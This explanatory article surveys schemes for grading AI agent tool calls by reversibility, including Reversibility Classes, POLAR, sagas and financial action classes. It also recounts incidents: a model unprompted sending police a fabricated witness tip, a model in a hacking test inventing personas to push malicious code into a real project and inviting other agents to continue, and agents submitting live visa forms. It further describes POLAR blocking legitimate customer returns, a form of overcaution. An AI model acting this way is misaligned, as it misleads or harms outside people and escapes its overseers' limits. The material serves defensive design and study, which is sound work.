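A Terraform plan lists what Terraform would destroy, but it doesn't show whether it could be restored. Two research projects from 2026 grade each tool call, before it runs, by whether it can be undone. Reversibility Classes, which Waghmare and Sufi published in November, uses written rules to give each call one of five levels. POLAR, published in October, searches for further actions that would undo the call and scores what it finds.

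### Five levels

The table lists the levels and the policy Waghmare and Sufi suggest for each. The examples apply their definitions to ordinary cases and don't come from their list of rated tools.

| Level | What undoing the action takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Run | Read a calendar |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state that the user may write and no outsider has seen replaced | Run, then notify the user | Edit a private file after saving a copy |
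| R2, compensable | A known further action with a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Delete `build/` |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Revoke a colleague's access |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would undo it | Never run without explicit authorization | Email a customer |

Deleting `build/` is R2, or R4 if the folder also holds the only copy of someone's notes, because the scale grades a call by its worst effect.

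Revoking a colleague's access looks easier to undo, since the agent could probably restore it within seconds. Waghmare and Sufi still put changes to access, credentials and availability in R3. They acknowledge that R3 therefore includes both changes that a person has to repair and changes placed there because of their category.

An email to a customer is R4 even if the sender can delete the stored message. But if an agent moves a meeting and the calendar notifies the guests, the scheme grades the call by the move alone, because it treats such notices as incidental. Waghmare and Sufi write that the boundary between intended and incidental disclosure needs clearer guidance.

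The classifier assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognize, unless a trusted author has supplied tool hints from which it can derive a level. A new tool that only tells the time would therefore trigger a prompt until someone classified it.

The released software makes fewer distinctions than the table. By default it asks the user before any R2, R3 or R4 call and leaves R0 and R1 calls to the host's existing rules, so a refundable booking would trigger the same kind of prompt as a leak of customer records.

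### A saved copy before the call

A company can lower some calls to R1 by saving the earlier state first. It has to declare what it will save, how to restore it and how long it will keep the copy. The classifier must also receive confirmation that the copy exists before the call runs. If saving fails, the call returns to its original level. When Waghmare and Sufi made the copy unavailable in their file tests, the call returned to R4 and the edit did not run.

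A copy of one file justifies a lower level only for changes to that file, not for a payment or for an automated job that the change sets off. The classifier doesn't make the copy or check that it would survive the action. At PocketOS, the backups existed before the deletion but became unavailable along with the volume.

Automated planning, a field of AI that works out sequences of actions leading to a goal, gives a precise reason for saving the state beforehand. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, describe a state as a set of facts and an action as something that adds and removes facts. Let $a[s]$ be the state that results from action $a$ in state $s$. The action is uniformly reversible over a set of states $S$ if one fixed sequence of further actions, $\pi$, always leads back:

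$$\pi[a[s]] = s \quad \text{for every } s \in S \text{ in which } a \text{ can run}$$

Suppose an agent runs a command that makes a shared folder private. If the command works only on public folders, making the folder public again restores the earlier state. If it also succeeds on private folders, the same undo would expose a folder that was private to begin with. Choosing the right undo then requires a record of the folder's state before the command ran.

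Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem in a database tool that changes rows. The tool makes its changes permanent before it returns a result, so a rollback sent afterwards had no open transaction to cancel. They could reverse the change only because their test program had saved the old values.

Planning researchers care about reversibility partly because an irreversible action can lead to a dead end, a state from which the goal can't be reached. Similar ideas appear in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and reward. Waghmare and Sufi cite work by Krakovna and colleagues that penalizes an agent for disrupting its ability to reach other states, and work by Eysenbach and colleagues that trains agents to avoid states they can't reliably leave.

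A ticket cancelled for a fee doesn't meet the strict planning definition. R2 covers cases like this, where the user accepts a limited difference.

### When the undo works and still does damage

Waghmare and Sufi also tested specific ways of undoing an action, using small artificial files and databases. In one test, an agent edited a file, a later edit changed a different paragraph, and the test program then restored the saved copy. The file matched the saved copy exactly, but the later edit was lost. This happened with all four versions of the test file.

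Two more careful procedures avoided this. One restored the saved copy only if the file had not changed since the agent's edit. The other, a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, then removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. If both edits had changed the same line, the merge stopped without changing anything.

A database test shows why comparing the result of an undo with the starting state isn't enough. An agent created a table, a later writer added a row, and the undo dropped the table. The database then matched its starting state, so the comparison succeeded even though the new row was lost.

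The registry, Waghmare and Sufi's list of rated tools, gives R1 to `git_commit`, a tool that saves a set of changes in Git. Its documented undo, a soft reset, moves the project's history back one step and leaves the files as they are. This worked for ordinary commits but failed in two situations:

- If a colleague had committed something in the meantime, going back one step removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's file was still on disk.
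- If the agent's commit had completed a merge of two lines of work, the undo restored the files and the branch but not the markers by which Git remembers that a merge is pending. The files look right, but the next commit would record an ordinary change instead of a merge.

Closing a browser tab can also destroy work, such as a half-written form. Reopening the closed tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. If the page had saved every keystroke on the computer, the text returned in all three browsers. Unsaved text in a rich-text editor, which allows formatting, didn't return in any of them. Safari ran on a normal desktop and the other two ran under automation, so the differences may not come from the browsers alone.

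These experiments show that a particular undo can fail, but they don't measure how often undo fails in practice. Waghmare and Sufi chose the situations to test specific claims and used only a few texts in each. The results still show that a label assigned in advance can't guarantee an undo will work. A host may be able to check before the call that a saved copy exists, but it can't predict whether a colleague will edit the file before someone restores it.

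### How far the labels can be trusted

The registry covers 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers. Waghmare and Sufi wrote it with AI assistance and still treat the labels as drafts. To check the labels, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, chosen to include every R1 and R2 tool, and rated 148 of them.

| Level in the registry | Tools | Rated in the review | Review gave the same level |
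|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 333 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 18 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 115 | 34 | 30 |
| Total | 536 | 148 | 75 |

The review agreed with 51% of the labels overall, including 58 of 68 at the two ends of the scale but only 17 of 80 in the middle. Because the middle levels are rare in the registry, weighting each level by its number of tools would raise the agreement to about 74%.

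The R1 row matters most because R1 is the only level at which a tool may change something without approval. The review moved 30 of the 31 R1 tools to a level that requires approval. The registry and the review disagree partly because they make different assumptions about who might see a change and who could repair it. The registry's ratings may be too lenient, or the review's too strict.

The review isn't independent, because Sufi is a coauthor and approved an AI's suggestions in batches for 139 of the 148 ratings. Some suggestions were wrong, such as an R0 rating for a browser search tool that could write its results to a file. Ratings by two people working separately, without suggestions, would show much better whether the five levels mean the same thing to different users.

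The 115 R4 tools make up 21% of the registry, while Claude judged 0.8% of calls irreversible in Anthropic's study. These figures measure different things because the study's figure is a share of calls, while the registry counts each tool once and rates it by its broadest effect, however rarely an agent uses it that way.

Waghmare and Sufi also compared their labels with the protocol's tool hints. They found usable hints for 481 of the tools and translated them into levels. Tools marked read-only became R0, and any others that reach outside systems became R4. Of the remaining tools, those that only add something became R1, and destructive ones became R3. No combination of hints leads to R2, because no hint covers compensation.

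The translated hints differed from the registry for 118 tools, or 24.5%. The hints were usually stricter, most often because they rated a tool that reaches outside systems R4 when the registry rated it R3. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the user gets a prompt. Only the hints would trigger a prompt for 41 of these, and only the registry would for the other 20. Nobody has established the correct labels, so these figures are rates of disagreement, not error rates.

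### A guard that tracks what the session has read

Labeling each call separately can't catch a theft that combines harmless-looking calls, like the one with `read_note` and `fetch_page`. Waghmare and Sufi's software addresses this with a session guard. Once an agent has read data in a session, the guard raises the label to R4 on any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list.

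They tested the guard on recordings of 2,158 agent runs from two public benchmarks, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. AgentDojo plants an attacker's instructions in what the agent reads, and τ²-bench simulates customer service. For each recorded call, they worked out whether the guard would have asked a person, and whether two other rules would have. One is a simple read/write rule, which asks before any call that changes something, and the other asks only about high-severity calls.

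The attacker's goal was met in 47 runs. Waghmare and Sufi could identify the action responsible in 29 of them and left out the other 18.

| Rule | Attack actions stopped for approval, of 29 | Prompts in the 1,209 runs without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity calls only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Read/write rule | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

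The guard catches 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule, with nine more prompts. The read/write rule lets an agent open a web page without asking, since opening a page changes nothing, while the guard treats the web address as a possible way to send data out. The whole gain depends on that assumption. The last row shows that without it, the guard stops the same number of attack actions as the read/write rule.

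The small overall increase in prompts also depends on the mix of tasks. Of the 1,209 runs without an attack, 1,112 were customer service tasks, in which the two rules produced the same number of prompts. All 11 extra catches came from AgentDojo's tasks in the workplace chat program Slack. In the ordinary Slack runs, prompts rose from 34 to 47 (38%), though a small drop in AgentDojo's office tasks offset part of that increase. An agent that often reads private data and browses the web would probably prompt its user much more under the guard, unless someone kept the list of approved destinations up to date.

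Either rule would interrupt more than one call in five in ordinary runs. Saved copies reduced the number of prompts only from 1,904 to 1,903, because just one file edit in those runs qualified for the lower level. The recordings also can't show whether a person would have refused a call, or how the agent would have behaved after a refusal.

### Compensation and sagas

Databases used compensation before AI systems did, because transactions work badly when a job takes a long time or involves several companies. An airline, for example, won't keep its records locked while a hotel checks whether it has a room.

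Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, trace the usual solution, the saga, to Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem in 1987. A saga splits the job into smaller transactions, $T_1, T_2, \ldots$, each of which takes effect at once. Every transaction $T_i$ has a compensating transaction $C_i$. If step $j$ fails, the system runs the compensations for the completed steps in reverse order:

$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_{j-1}, C_{j-1}, \ldots, C_2, C_1$$

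*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car. If the car booking fails, the agent cancels the hotel and then the flight. It cancels in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

Chang and Geng's system, SagaLLM, uses language models to plan the job and prepare the compensations. In RAC, the agent works step by step while a separate program logs its tool calls. When a call fails, the program retries it, then looks for an alternative, and as a last resort compensates everything in the log in reverse order. To do this, it needs the undo tool for each step, such as `cancel_flight` for `book_flight`. A developer can name the undo tool, or a server's author can add it to the original tool as an extra annotation, since the Model Context Protocol's four hints don't include it.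 If neither does, RAC relies on a language model's guess.

In one of Perera and colleagues' tests, an agent had to book separate flights for three people. The third booking always failed, so the agent should have cancelled the first two. RAC did this in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one, and an ordinary agent in none, even when told to clean up after failures. With the more capable model GPT-5.4, every method failed all three times. The ranking is uncertain because the samples are tiny and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's code to run it. But it seems clear that careful instructions or a better model won't reliably get an agent to clean up a half-finished job.

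Agents can also compensate far more often than necessary. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on one scheduling test, SagaLLM kept replanning and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. This wasted only computing because the test was a simulation, but with real bookings each cancellation might have incurred a fee.

If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. A rollback would therefore skip an email that the agent had already sent, because no tool can unsend it. Perera and colleagues call this assumption a simplification that may need more work. Waghmare and Sufi assume the opposite by default about an unknown tool.

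Before a rollback, a system should at least show users which effects will remain. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a dialog that does this for agents operating ordinary applications through the screen. The dialog shows which steps the system would restore and marks the effects that it can't compensate for automatically. Zhai and colleagues similarly distinguish the agent's context, which a host can always roll back by truncating the conversation, from the state of the world, which it often can't. For example, deleting messages from the conversation doesn't cancel a flight the agent booked.

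Sagas also start only when something reports a failure. The PocketOS deletion and the `terraform destroy` command at DataTalks.Club both succeeded, so a saga that waited for a tool error would have done nothing. In such cases, the host has to look for a way to undo the action before it runs.

### POLAR and the weakest step

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) searches for an undo sequence, as the planner does, and allows some loss to remain, as the saga does. A person first records how the effects of each tool that changes something could be undone, using five possible relations. In the table, $w$ is that person's confidence in the entry and $\ell$ is the loss that remains after compensation, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

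| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Another tool exactly undoes this one | $w$ |
| Bounded | The tool can undo itself while some condition holds | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Compensation | Another tool undoes it at a loss | $w(1-\ell)$ |
| Consumption | The tool uses up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use certificate | 0 |
| External effect | The tool sends something out or hands the customer to a person | 0 |

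When the agent proposes a change, POLAR looks up the current state in the database and searches the written relations for a sequence that would undo it. The sequence's score is that of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u)$$

POLAR refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. It doesn't run the undo to check that it works, and it doesn't need a language model to decide.

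In an invented example, an agent wants to book a $200 ticket, which the airline would refund less a $20 fee. The person who wrote the entry has a confidence of 0.95 that cancelling compensates for booking, and rates the loss at 0.10, the fee's share of the price. The score is 0.95 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.855, so the booking goes ahead. With a $50 fee, the loss would be 0.25 and the score about 0.71, so POLAR would refuse. If the agent proposed the booking with the $20 fee together with an emailed certificate, the email would score 0, which would make the whole sequence score 0.

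Taking the minimum prevents many easily undone steps from hiding one irreversible step, but it ignores how losses add up. Ten such bookings would score 0.855, the same as one, although cancelling them all would cost $200 in fees. POLAR calculates a total loss, but only to choose among undo sequences that have already passed the threshold.

The writer also fixes the type of cost in advance, such as a cancellation fee, so a $200 ticket and a $20,000 ticket covered by the same entry would get the same score. Kang and colleagues state that the score measures recoverability, not overall safety or whether the user authorized the action.

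POLAR's scale is less precise than its decimals suggest. The 979 undo sequences it approved had only four different scores: 1.00, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. About a third had one of the two lower scores, and raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.86 would reject all of those. In practice POLAR sorts actions into a few categories, much as Reversibility Classes does, but it treats compensation more leniently. Reversibility Classes would rate the $200 booking R2, which calls for a prompt or an agreed budget, whereas POLAR lets it run.

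### Where blocking helped and where it hurt

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the airline, shop and telephone company tasks of τ²-bench. They attempted 150 runs with POLAR and 150 without it for each of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The average reward, which measures how well the agent did the tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, was higher with POLAR in eight of the 18. The table shows the two smallest models and the two that did best without POLAR.

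| Model | Airline, no check | Airline, POLAR | Shop, no check | Shop, POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | 0.473 | 0.047 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 | 0.462 | 0.213 | 0.113 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 | 0.453 | 0.455 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 | 0.541 | 0.383 | 0.173 |

Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. In a stricter comparison of matching runs, the 95% confidence interval lay entirely above zero in four combinations and entirely below zero in four others.

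POLAR hurt the stronger agents in both the airline and the shop, probably because a strong agent makes fewer mistaken calls, so a block more often stops a correct one. Kang and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, because they have no labels showing which blocked calls were mistakes. Their chart comparing baseline scores with changes in score also exaggerates the pattern somewhat, since the changes are calculated from the baseline scores.

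POLAR checks whether an action can be undone but ignores whether the user asked for it, which may explain the shop results more specifically. The calls it blocked most often there were returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which it treats as external effects with a score of 0. For gpt-oss-120B, it blocked returns 150 times. But a customer who asks to return a pair of shoes wants that irreversible action, so an agent that refuses has failed at the task.

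Kang and colleagues also tested a check in which GPT-4o mini judged each proposed change in the context of the conversation, so it could take the request into account. In the shop tasks, this check did better than POLAR with five of the six agents, but with three of those five it did worse than no check. In the airline tasks, POLAR did better with all six.

Even POLAR's airline gains may not come from its search for ways to undo actions. In a separate test with Qwen3 8B, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses. The airline tasks have none, because rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number, so this version refused almost every change. It still gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Perera and colleagues point out that an agent can succeed on some of this benchmark's tasks by declining to act, which would favor a check that refuses nearly everything.

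The test doesn't show how many harmful actions POLAR prevented, because nobody labeled the 1,745 blocked calls as harmful or harmless. Without those labels, the blocks can't be used to calculate a miss rate or a false alarm rate.

Asking the customer to confirm instead of refusing might have avoided many of the shop's losses. POLAR has a mode that does this. It looks for a recent "yes" or similar word in the customer's messages and asks for confirmation if it finds none. Kang and colleagues don't report the mode's results because their stored records conflict. The word search is crude, and its Korean version can't yet recognize a refusal.

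### Twelve classes for financial agents

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, grades actions for banks and other financial firms. Its twelve classes run from actions without side effects to actions that extend what the agent itself can do.

| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Read records, run calculations | Not applicable |
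| A3, A4 | Draft an email, recommend a decision | Fully reversible |
| A5 | Write a case note, open a pull request | Reversible |
| A6 | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible |
| A7 | Notify a customer, publish something | Hard to reverse |
| A8 | Block a card, trade within a cancellation window | Partially reversible |
| A9 | Release a wire transfer | Irreversible |
| A10 | File a report with a regulator | Irreversible, with legal effect |
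| A11 | Change permissions, deploy to production | Irreversible, and adds to other risks |
| A12 | Create other agents or give them credentials | Adds to other risks |

The order depends on more than reversibility. A partially reversible trade ranks above a customer notice that is hard to reverse, and the highest class concerns delegation. A bank lists which classes each agent may and may not use, and can compare that list with the agent's actual permissions. It also has to consider what a group of agents can do together. If one fetches account data, another prepares a payment and a third submits it, the group can move money even though no single agent does the whole job.

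The draft calls a permission change irreversible, but Waghmare and Sufi rate it R3. The schemes differ even more about a message sent to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi rate it R4, POLAR scores emailing a certificate as 0, and the financial draft calls a customer notice hard to reverse. Zhai and colleagues and *Task-State Governance* treat a mistaken message as something that can be compensated for. A host that followed these last two could let an agent message a customer without asking and rely on a second message to correct any mistake.

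## Messages, posts and form submissions

The grading schemes disagree most about messages, and a false tip sent to the Philadelphia police is a good test case. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, submitted the tip, about an unsolved homicide, through the police website PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com. Nobody had asked it to contact the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic was running a test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a tip form, and carried them out.

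The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length, adds that the website gave no description of the perpetrator. The tip asked the police to get in touch, but the model left the name and contact fields empty.

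The tip seems to have done little harm. The notification email landed in a spam folder, and the department never passed the tip on for investigation. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October (8 October by its own account). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) counts the tip among several cases with "minimal real-world impact".

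### What the form did without destroying anything

Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The tip broke none of these rules. It added one record to a database and deleted nothing, and the police found no sign of a breach in their systems. The model may have left the contact fields blank to obey the rule on personal data, which would have made the tip harder to check because detectives can't call back an anonymous witness.

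A detective who believed the tip could have spent days on it or looked harder at the wrong person. Anthropic says Claude appears to have been producing example content for the task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. That may well be true, but the police received only a first-person statement from an apparent witness. Clicking the same button would have been nearly harmless if the text had begun with "test, please ignore".

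Claude Code's reviewer compares an action with the user's request. That comparison would have been difficult here because the instruction was to invent tasks and perform them, so there was no specific request for the tip to contradict. "Minimal impact" is also a judgment after the fact, since it depended on the department's spam filter, which a host can't know about when it decides whether to allow a submission.

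Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it trusts its monitoring. It also built tooling that blocked every case in the report in the company's own tests. Those tests are weak evidence that the tooling would block cases nobody has found yet, because Anthropic already knew what it had to catch.

### Why messages form a class of their own

Restoring a file or a database requires control over it. A message mainly affects what its reader knows or believes, which the sender doesn't control. Waghmare and Sufi's third condition for restoration, that no outsider has seen the changed state, fails as soon as someone opens the message. A correction can fix a wrong date if the same person reads both messages, but it can't undo a disclosure.

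People also act on a message partly because of who sent it, whereas a program reads a configuration file the same way whoever edited it. An instruction to change a supplier's bank details is more likely to be followed if it comes from the finance director's account than from an unknown address. When an agent sends messages from the user's mailbox, recipients give them the weight they would give the user's own. The Philadelphia tip relied on the credibility of a witness who didn't exist.

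Some messages have legal effect. An email can accept an offer, give notice on a lease or admit fault, and the sender may not be free to withdraw it. For this reason, the financial draft ranks a report to a regulator above a wire transfer. Blaming the software does not help the sender much. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

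Finally, the recipient never agreed to deal with an agent. Users who run an agent on their own files have accepted some risk, but they can't accept it for anyone else. On 25 December 2025 Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go, received an unsolicited email thanking him for his work. It came from an agent in AI Village, a public experiment by the nonprofit Sage, whose organizers had told a group of agents to perform random acts of kindness. Willison reconstructed the episode from the project's public logs. The email was polite, openly came from an AI and leaked no secret, but Pike was still furious. Part of his anger was at the AI industry in general, but a correction would have made little sense, because the only thing to take back was having sent the email.

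A much worse case came from a UK AI Security Institute test that gave Claude Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model, a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Live internet access was deliberately on, and the safeguards against cyberattacks were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* describes the most serious of these. The agent invented online personas to try to get malicious code into a real GitHub project, but a human reviewer rejected the code. The agent then posted a public summary of its progress that invited other automated systems to continue the work.

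The financial draft treats a pull request as reversible and internal, which fits a company's own project, where colleagues expect proposals from each other. In a stranger's project, the reviewer had to spend time on a submission from people who didn't exist. Rejecting it kept the code out but left the invitation in place. That invitation was meant for other agents, which might have acted on it before any person saw it.

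### Trivial emails, second thoughts and drafts

Most emails are nothing like these. An agent that tells a colleague "Thursday works" has sent a message in the user's name and outside the user's control, but hardly anyone would want to be asked to approve it. Even if outbound actions form a single class, their consequences vary widely, as the table suggests. Its entries are judgments about ordinary cases.

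| Outbound act | Who reads it | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to the user | The user | The user ignores it |
| Reply in a running conversation | Someone who knows the user | A second message usually settles it |
| First email to a stranger | Someone who didn't expect it | The correction may go unread or look like more spam |
| Public post | Anyone, including other agents | Copies can outlive a deletion |
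| Form sent to an authority | Officials who may have to treat it as genuine | Withdrawing it takes their help, and it may count as a legal statement |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent sends 40 messages a day and the user would regret one in 200. Prompting before every message would stop one bad message per 200 prompts, or about one every five days. If the host prompted only for the last three rows, which make up 4 messages a day and include half of the regrettable ones, it would stop one bad message per 40 prompts and miss the other half. Whether that is better depends on how bad the missed messages are. They are replies to people who know the user, and a second message tends to fix the mistake.

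People seem to sort outbound acts in roughly this way, since Yan's participants refused the public post more often than any other unnecessary action.

Recalling a message is a useful safeguard if it happens before delivery. Gmail's "undo send" holds an email for up to 30 seconds, which is long enough for a person who notices a typo but too short for someone who isn't watching the agent. A host could hold an agent's emails for an hour, much as Railway now delays deletions. The hold would be useless in a live chat, though, and a sender can't impose one on another website's form.

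Once a message is delivered, whether it can be undone depends on whether anyone has read it, which the sender usually doesn't know. During the 72 days before Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip, deleting the unread record would have restored the earlier state almost perfectly, but neither side knew the tip existed. A correction depends on the sender noticing the error. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that the White House now requires companies to disclose such incidents.

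The third objection, that a draft has none of these drawbacks, is mostly right, and the line between drafting and sending is the most useful one for hosts to draw. The agent can write the email, choose the recipients and attach the file, while a person decides whether to send it. This is less convenient for the user, especially at night, when finished drafts sit unsent. A user who gets twenty good drafts a day may also start sending them without reading them.

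The boundary between drafting and sending can be awkward to enforce. Google's Gmail permission for writing drafts has long allowed sending too, so the host has to withhold the sending tool rather than rely on the permission. Typing into a web form can also share data before the form is submitted. In a 2022 study, Asuman Senol and colleagues crawled 100,000 popular websites and found that, on 1,844 of them when visited from the European Union, trackers collected an email address as soon as the crawler typed it. An agent told to fill in such a form without submitting it would still share the address.

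### What browser and personal agents ask about

The makers of browser and personal agents all leave the decision to send or publish to the user, but they word the rule differently. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent from January 2025, asked before finalizing actions with outside effects, such as placing an order or sending an email. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, which began as a pilot in August 2025, asked before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. Google's safeguards for Gemini's agent in Chrome, described in December 2025, include asking the user or handing over control before the agent completes a purchase, makes a payment or sends a message.

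OpenAI's newer personal agents, dots, leave more of this to the user. Each dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users define what their dots may do on their own and can add custom rules, and that a separate check runs before a dot acts.

A dot also looks for useful things to do when nobody has asked, which is when it would be most likely to send an unsolicited message. OpenAI restricts it to read-only tools for this background work, according to *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), a post written for a company that sells its own assistant. In OpenAI's example, a tester's dot noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it once he approved. Purchases also need the user's approval, with a face or fingerprint scan.

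The police tip is a useful test of these rules. The verdicts in the table are inferences from each company's published description, and companies often revise these rules.

| Agent | When it stops for the user | Would the rule cover the police tip? |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Before finalizing an action that affects the outside world | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data | Not clearly: the tip went to a private inbox and contained no personal data |
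| Gemini in Chrome, December 2025 | Before purchases, payments and messages, among others | Probably, if a web form counts as a message |
| Dots, 2026 | Depends on the user's settings, but unprompted work is read-only | Yes for unprompted work, otherwise depends on the settings |

A list of named acts leaves gaps like the one in the second row, which the rules in Anthropic's Philadelphia test also had. A general rule like Operator's avoids such gaps in principle, but the model has to recognize each time that an action affects the outside world.

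According to the system card, the safety report OpenAI published with Operator, the agent asked for confirmation on average about 92% of the time when it should have, across 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. This figure doesn't measure how often Operator asked needlessly. OpenAI also ran an earlier version without safeguards on 100 typical prompts, and one of its more serious errors was sending an email to the wrong recipient.

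The 8% miss rate comes from a model that is nearly two years old, on tasks that OpenAI chose because they were risky. It is still relevant because these products often rely on a model to decide when to ask for confirmation. A send button in the host's interface that only the user can press has no comparable miss rate, though the user can press it without reading what will be sent.

### A click has no label

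An email tool's call contains the recipients and the text, but a click on a screen may give the host only a position, because the word "Send" is in the screenshot and not in the call. Button labels can also be misleading. "Save" keeps a draft in a mail program but may submit the answers on an official form, and "Continue" can lead to another page or complete the transaction. Pressing Enter starts a new line in a document but sends the message in most chat programs.

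Anthropic's October report contains a case of this confusion. In one test, Claude was supposed to fill in forms on a government website and stop before submitting them. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that "several times Claude mistakenly submitted the form instead", because it expected another confirmation page, which many websites have. Claude understood the task and could see the screen, but it guessed wrong about what the button would do.

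In 2024 Zhuohao Zhang and colleagues at the University of Washington and Apple made an early attempt to classify consequential actions in mobile apps. They held workshops with experts to identify the ways a tap can matter, then collected sequences of screens and actions that ordinary users considered consequential. They used both to test language models. Giving a model the experts' categories helped it reason about a tap's effects, but the models remained unreliable on the subtler kinds of impact.

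Boyuan Zheng and colleagues built a larger test, WebGuard, in 2025. People labeled 4,939 actions on 193 websites as safe, low-risk or high-risk, and models had to predict the label before the action ran. Even the leading general models of the time caught fewer than 60% of the high-risk actions. Extra training on such examples raised a small model's catch rate from 20% to 76%. Newer models would probably do better, as they have on most tests of reading a screen. Some of the difficulty would remain, because two "Submit" buttons that look identical can behave differently depending on the code behind them.

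A host that controls the browser can also inspect the web request that a click triggers. Holding every POST request, the type that forms normally send, would have caught the police tip and probably the government forms, but it would also stop logins and the automatic saving of drafts. Because a program may use the same address and method to save a draft and to send it, the host may have to read the request's contents to tell the two apart. This works for a familiar mail service but poorly for a website the host has never visited.

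In Chrome, a second model checks each proposed action against the user's goal. Google gives it only metadata about the action, so that an attacker's hidden instructions on the page can't reach it directly. As a result, it has less information when a button's meaning depends on the page around it. Claude Code's reviewer has a similar limitation because it doesn't read tool output.

Restricting which sites an agent can reach avoids the need to judge from a button whether a click is consequential. Press reports link the government forms to 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the US State Department, which processed none of them. According to Cross (2026), in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*, the agents were meant to use practice environments, but these failed to load and the applications went to the live site. The form was the same in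 both places. If the network had allowed only the practice site, the agents' mistaken clicks would have produced an error message.

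## Payment authentication thresholds and agent spending

A payment comes with an amount and a recipient, while a click may give a host only a position on the screen. European law uses the amount and recipient to decide when a bank must get the customer's confirmation before making an electronic payment. Lawmakers wrote these rules to address stolen cards and passwords, years before agents could shop. The rules are still a useful model for agents because they combine several kinds of limit and regulators publish figures on the remaining fraud.

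### Two proofs of identity

The EU's 2015 payment services directive, known as PSD2, requires banks, card issuers and other payment providers to apply strong customer authentication when a customer accesses a payment account online, starts an electronic payment, or does anything else remotely that carries a risk of fraud. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the details and has applied since September 2019.

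The customer has to supply at least two independent proofs of different kinds, which can be something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) or something they are (such as a fingerprint). Independence means that a breach of one proof doesn't weaken the other, so a thief who learns the password still lacks the phone. An agent that holds the customer's password and can read their text messages undermines this independence, because a code sent by text no longer proves that a person is present.

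For a remote payment, the two proofs produce a code that works once. The provider has to show the customer the amount and the payee, and changing either one invalidates the code. The regulation's term for this is dynamic linking. A customer can also approve a batch of payments with one code, which covers the batch's total and the named payees.

For Claude Code's reviewer, an approval should also name its target. The reviewer is a model that interprets a conversation and can misjudge it, whereas a bank's computer only has to compare an amount and a payee with the ones in the authentication code.

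### Payments that can skip the check

Providers may skip authentication for the payments in the table. A further exemption, not shown, covers dedicated payment systems for companies.

| Payment | Limit per payment | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Low-value remote payment | €30 | Previous ones since the last check total no more than €100, or number no more than five |
| Contactless payment in a shop | €50 | Previous ones since the last check total no more than €150, or no more than five in a row |
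| Fare or parking fee at an unattended machine | None | None |
| Payment to a trusted payee | None | The customer put the payee on a list, and authenticated to do so |
| Recurring payment | None | Same amount and payee each time, and the customer authenticated the first |
| Transfer between the customer's own accounts | None | Both accounts are at the same provider |
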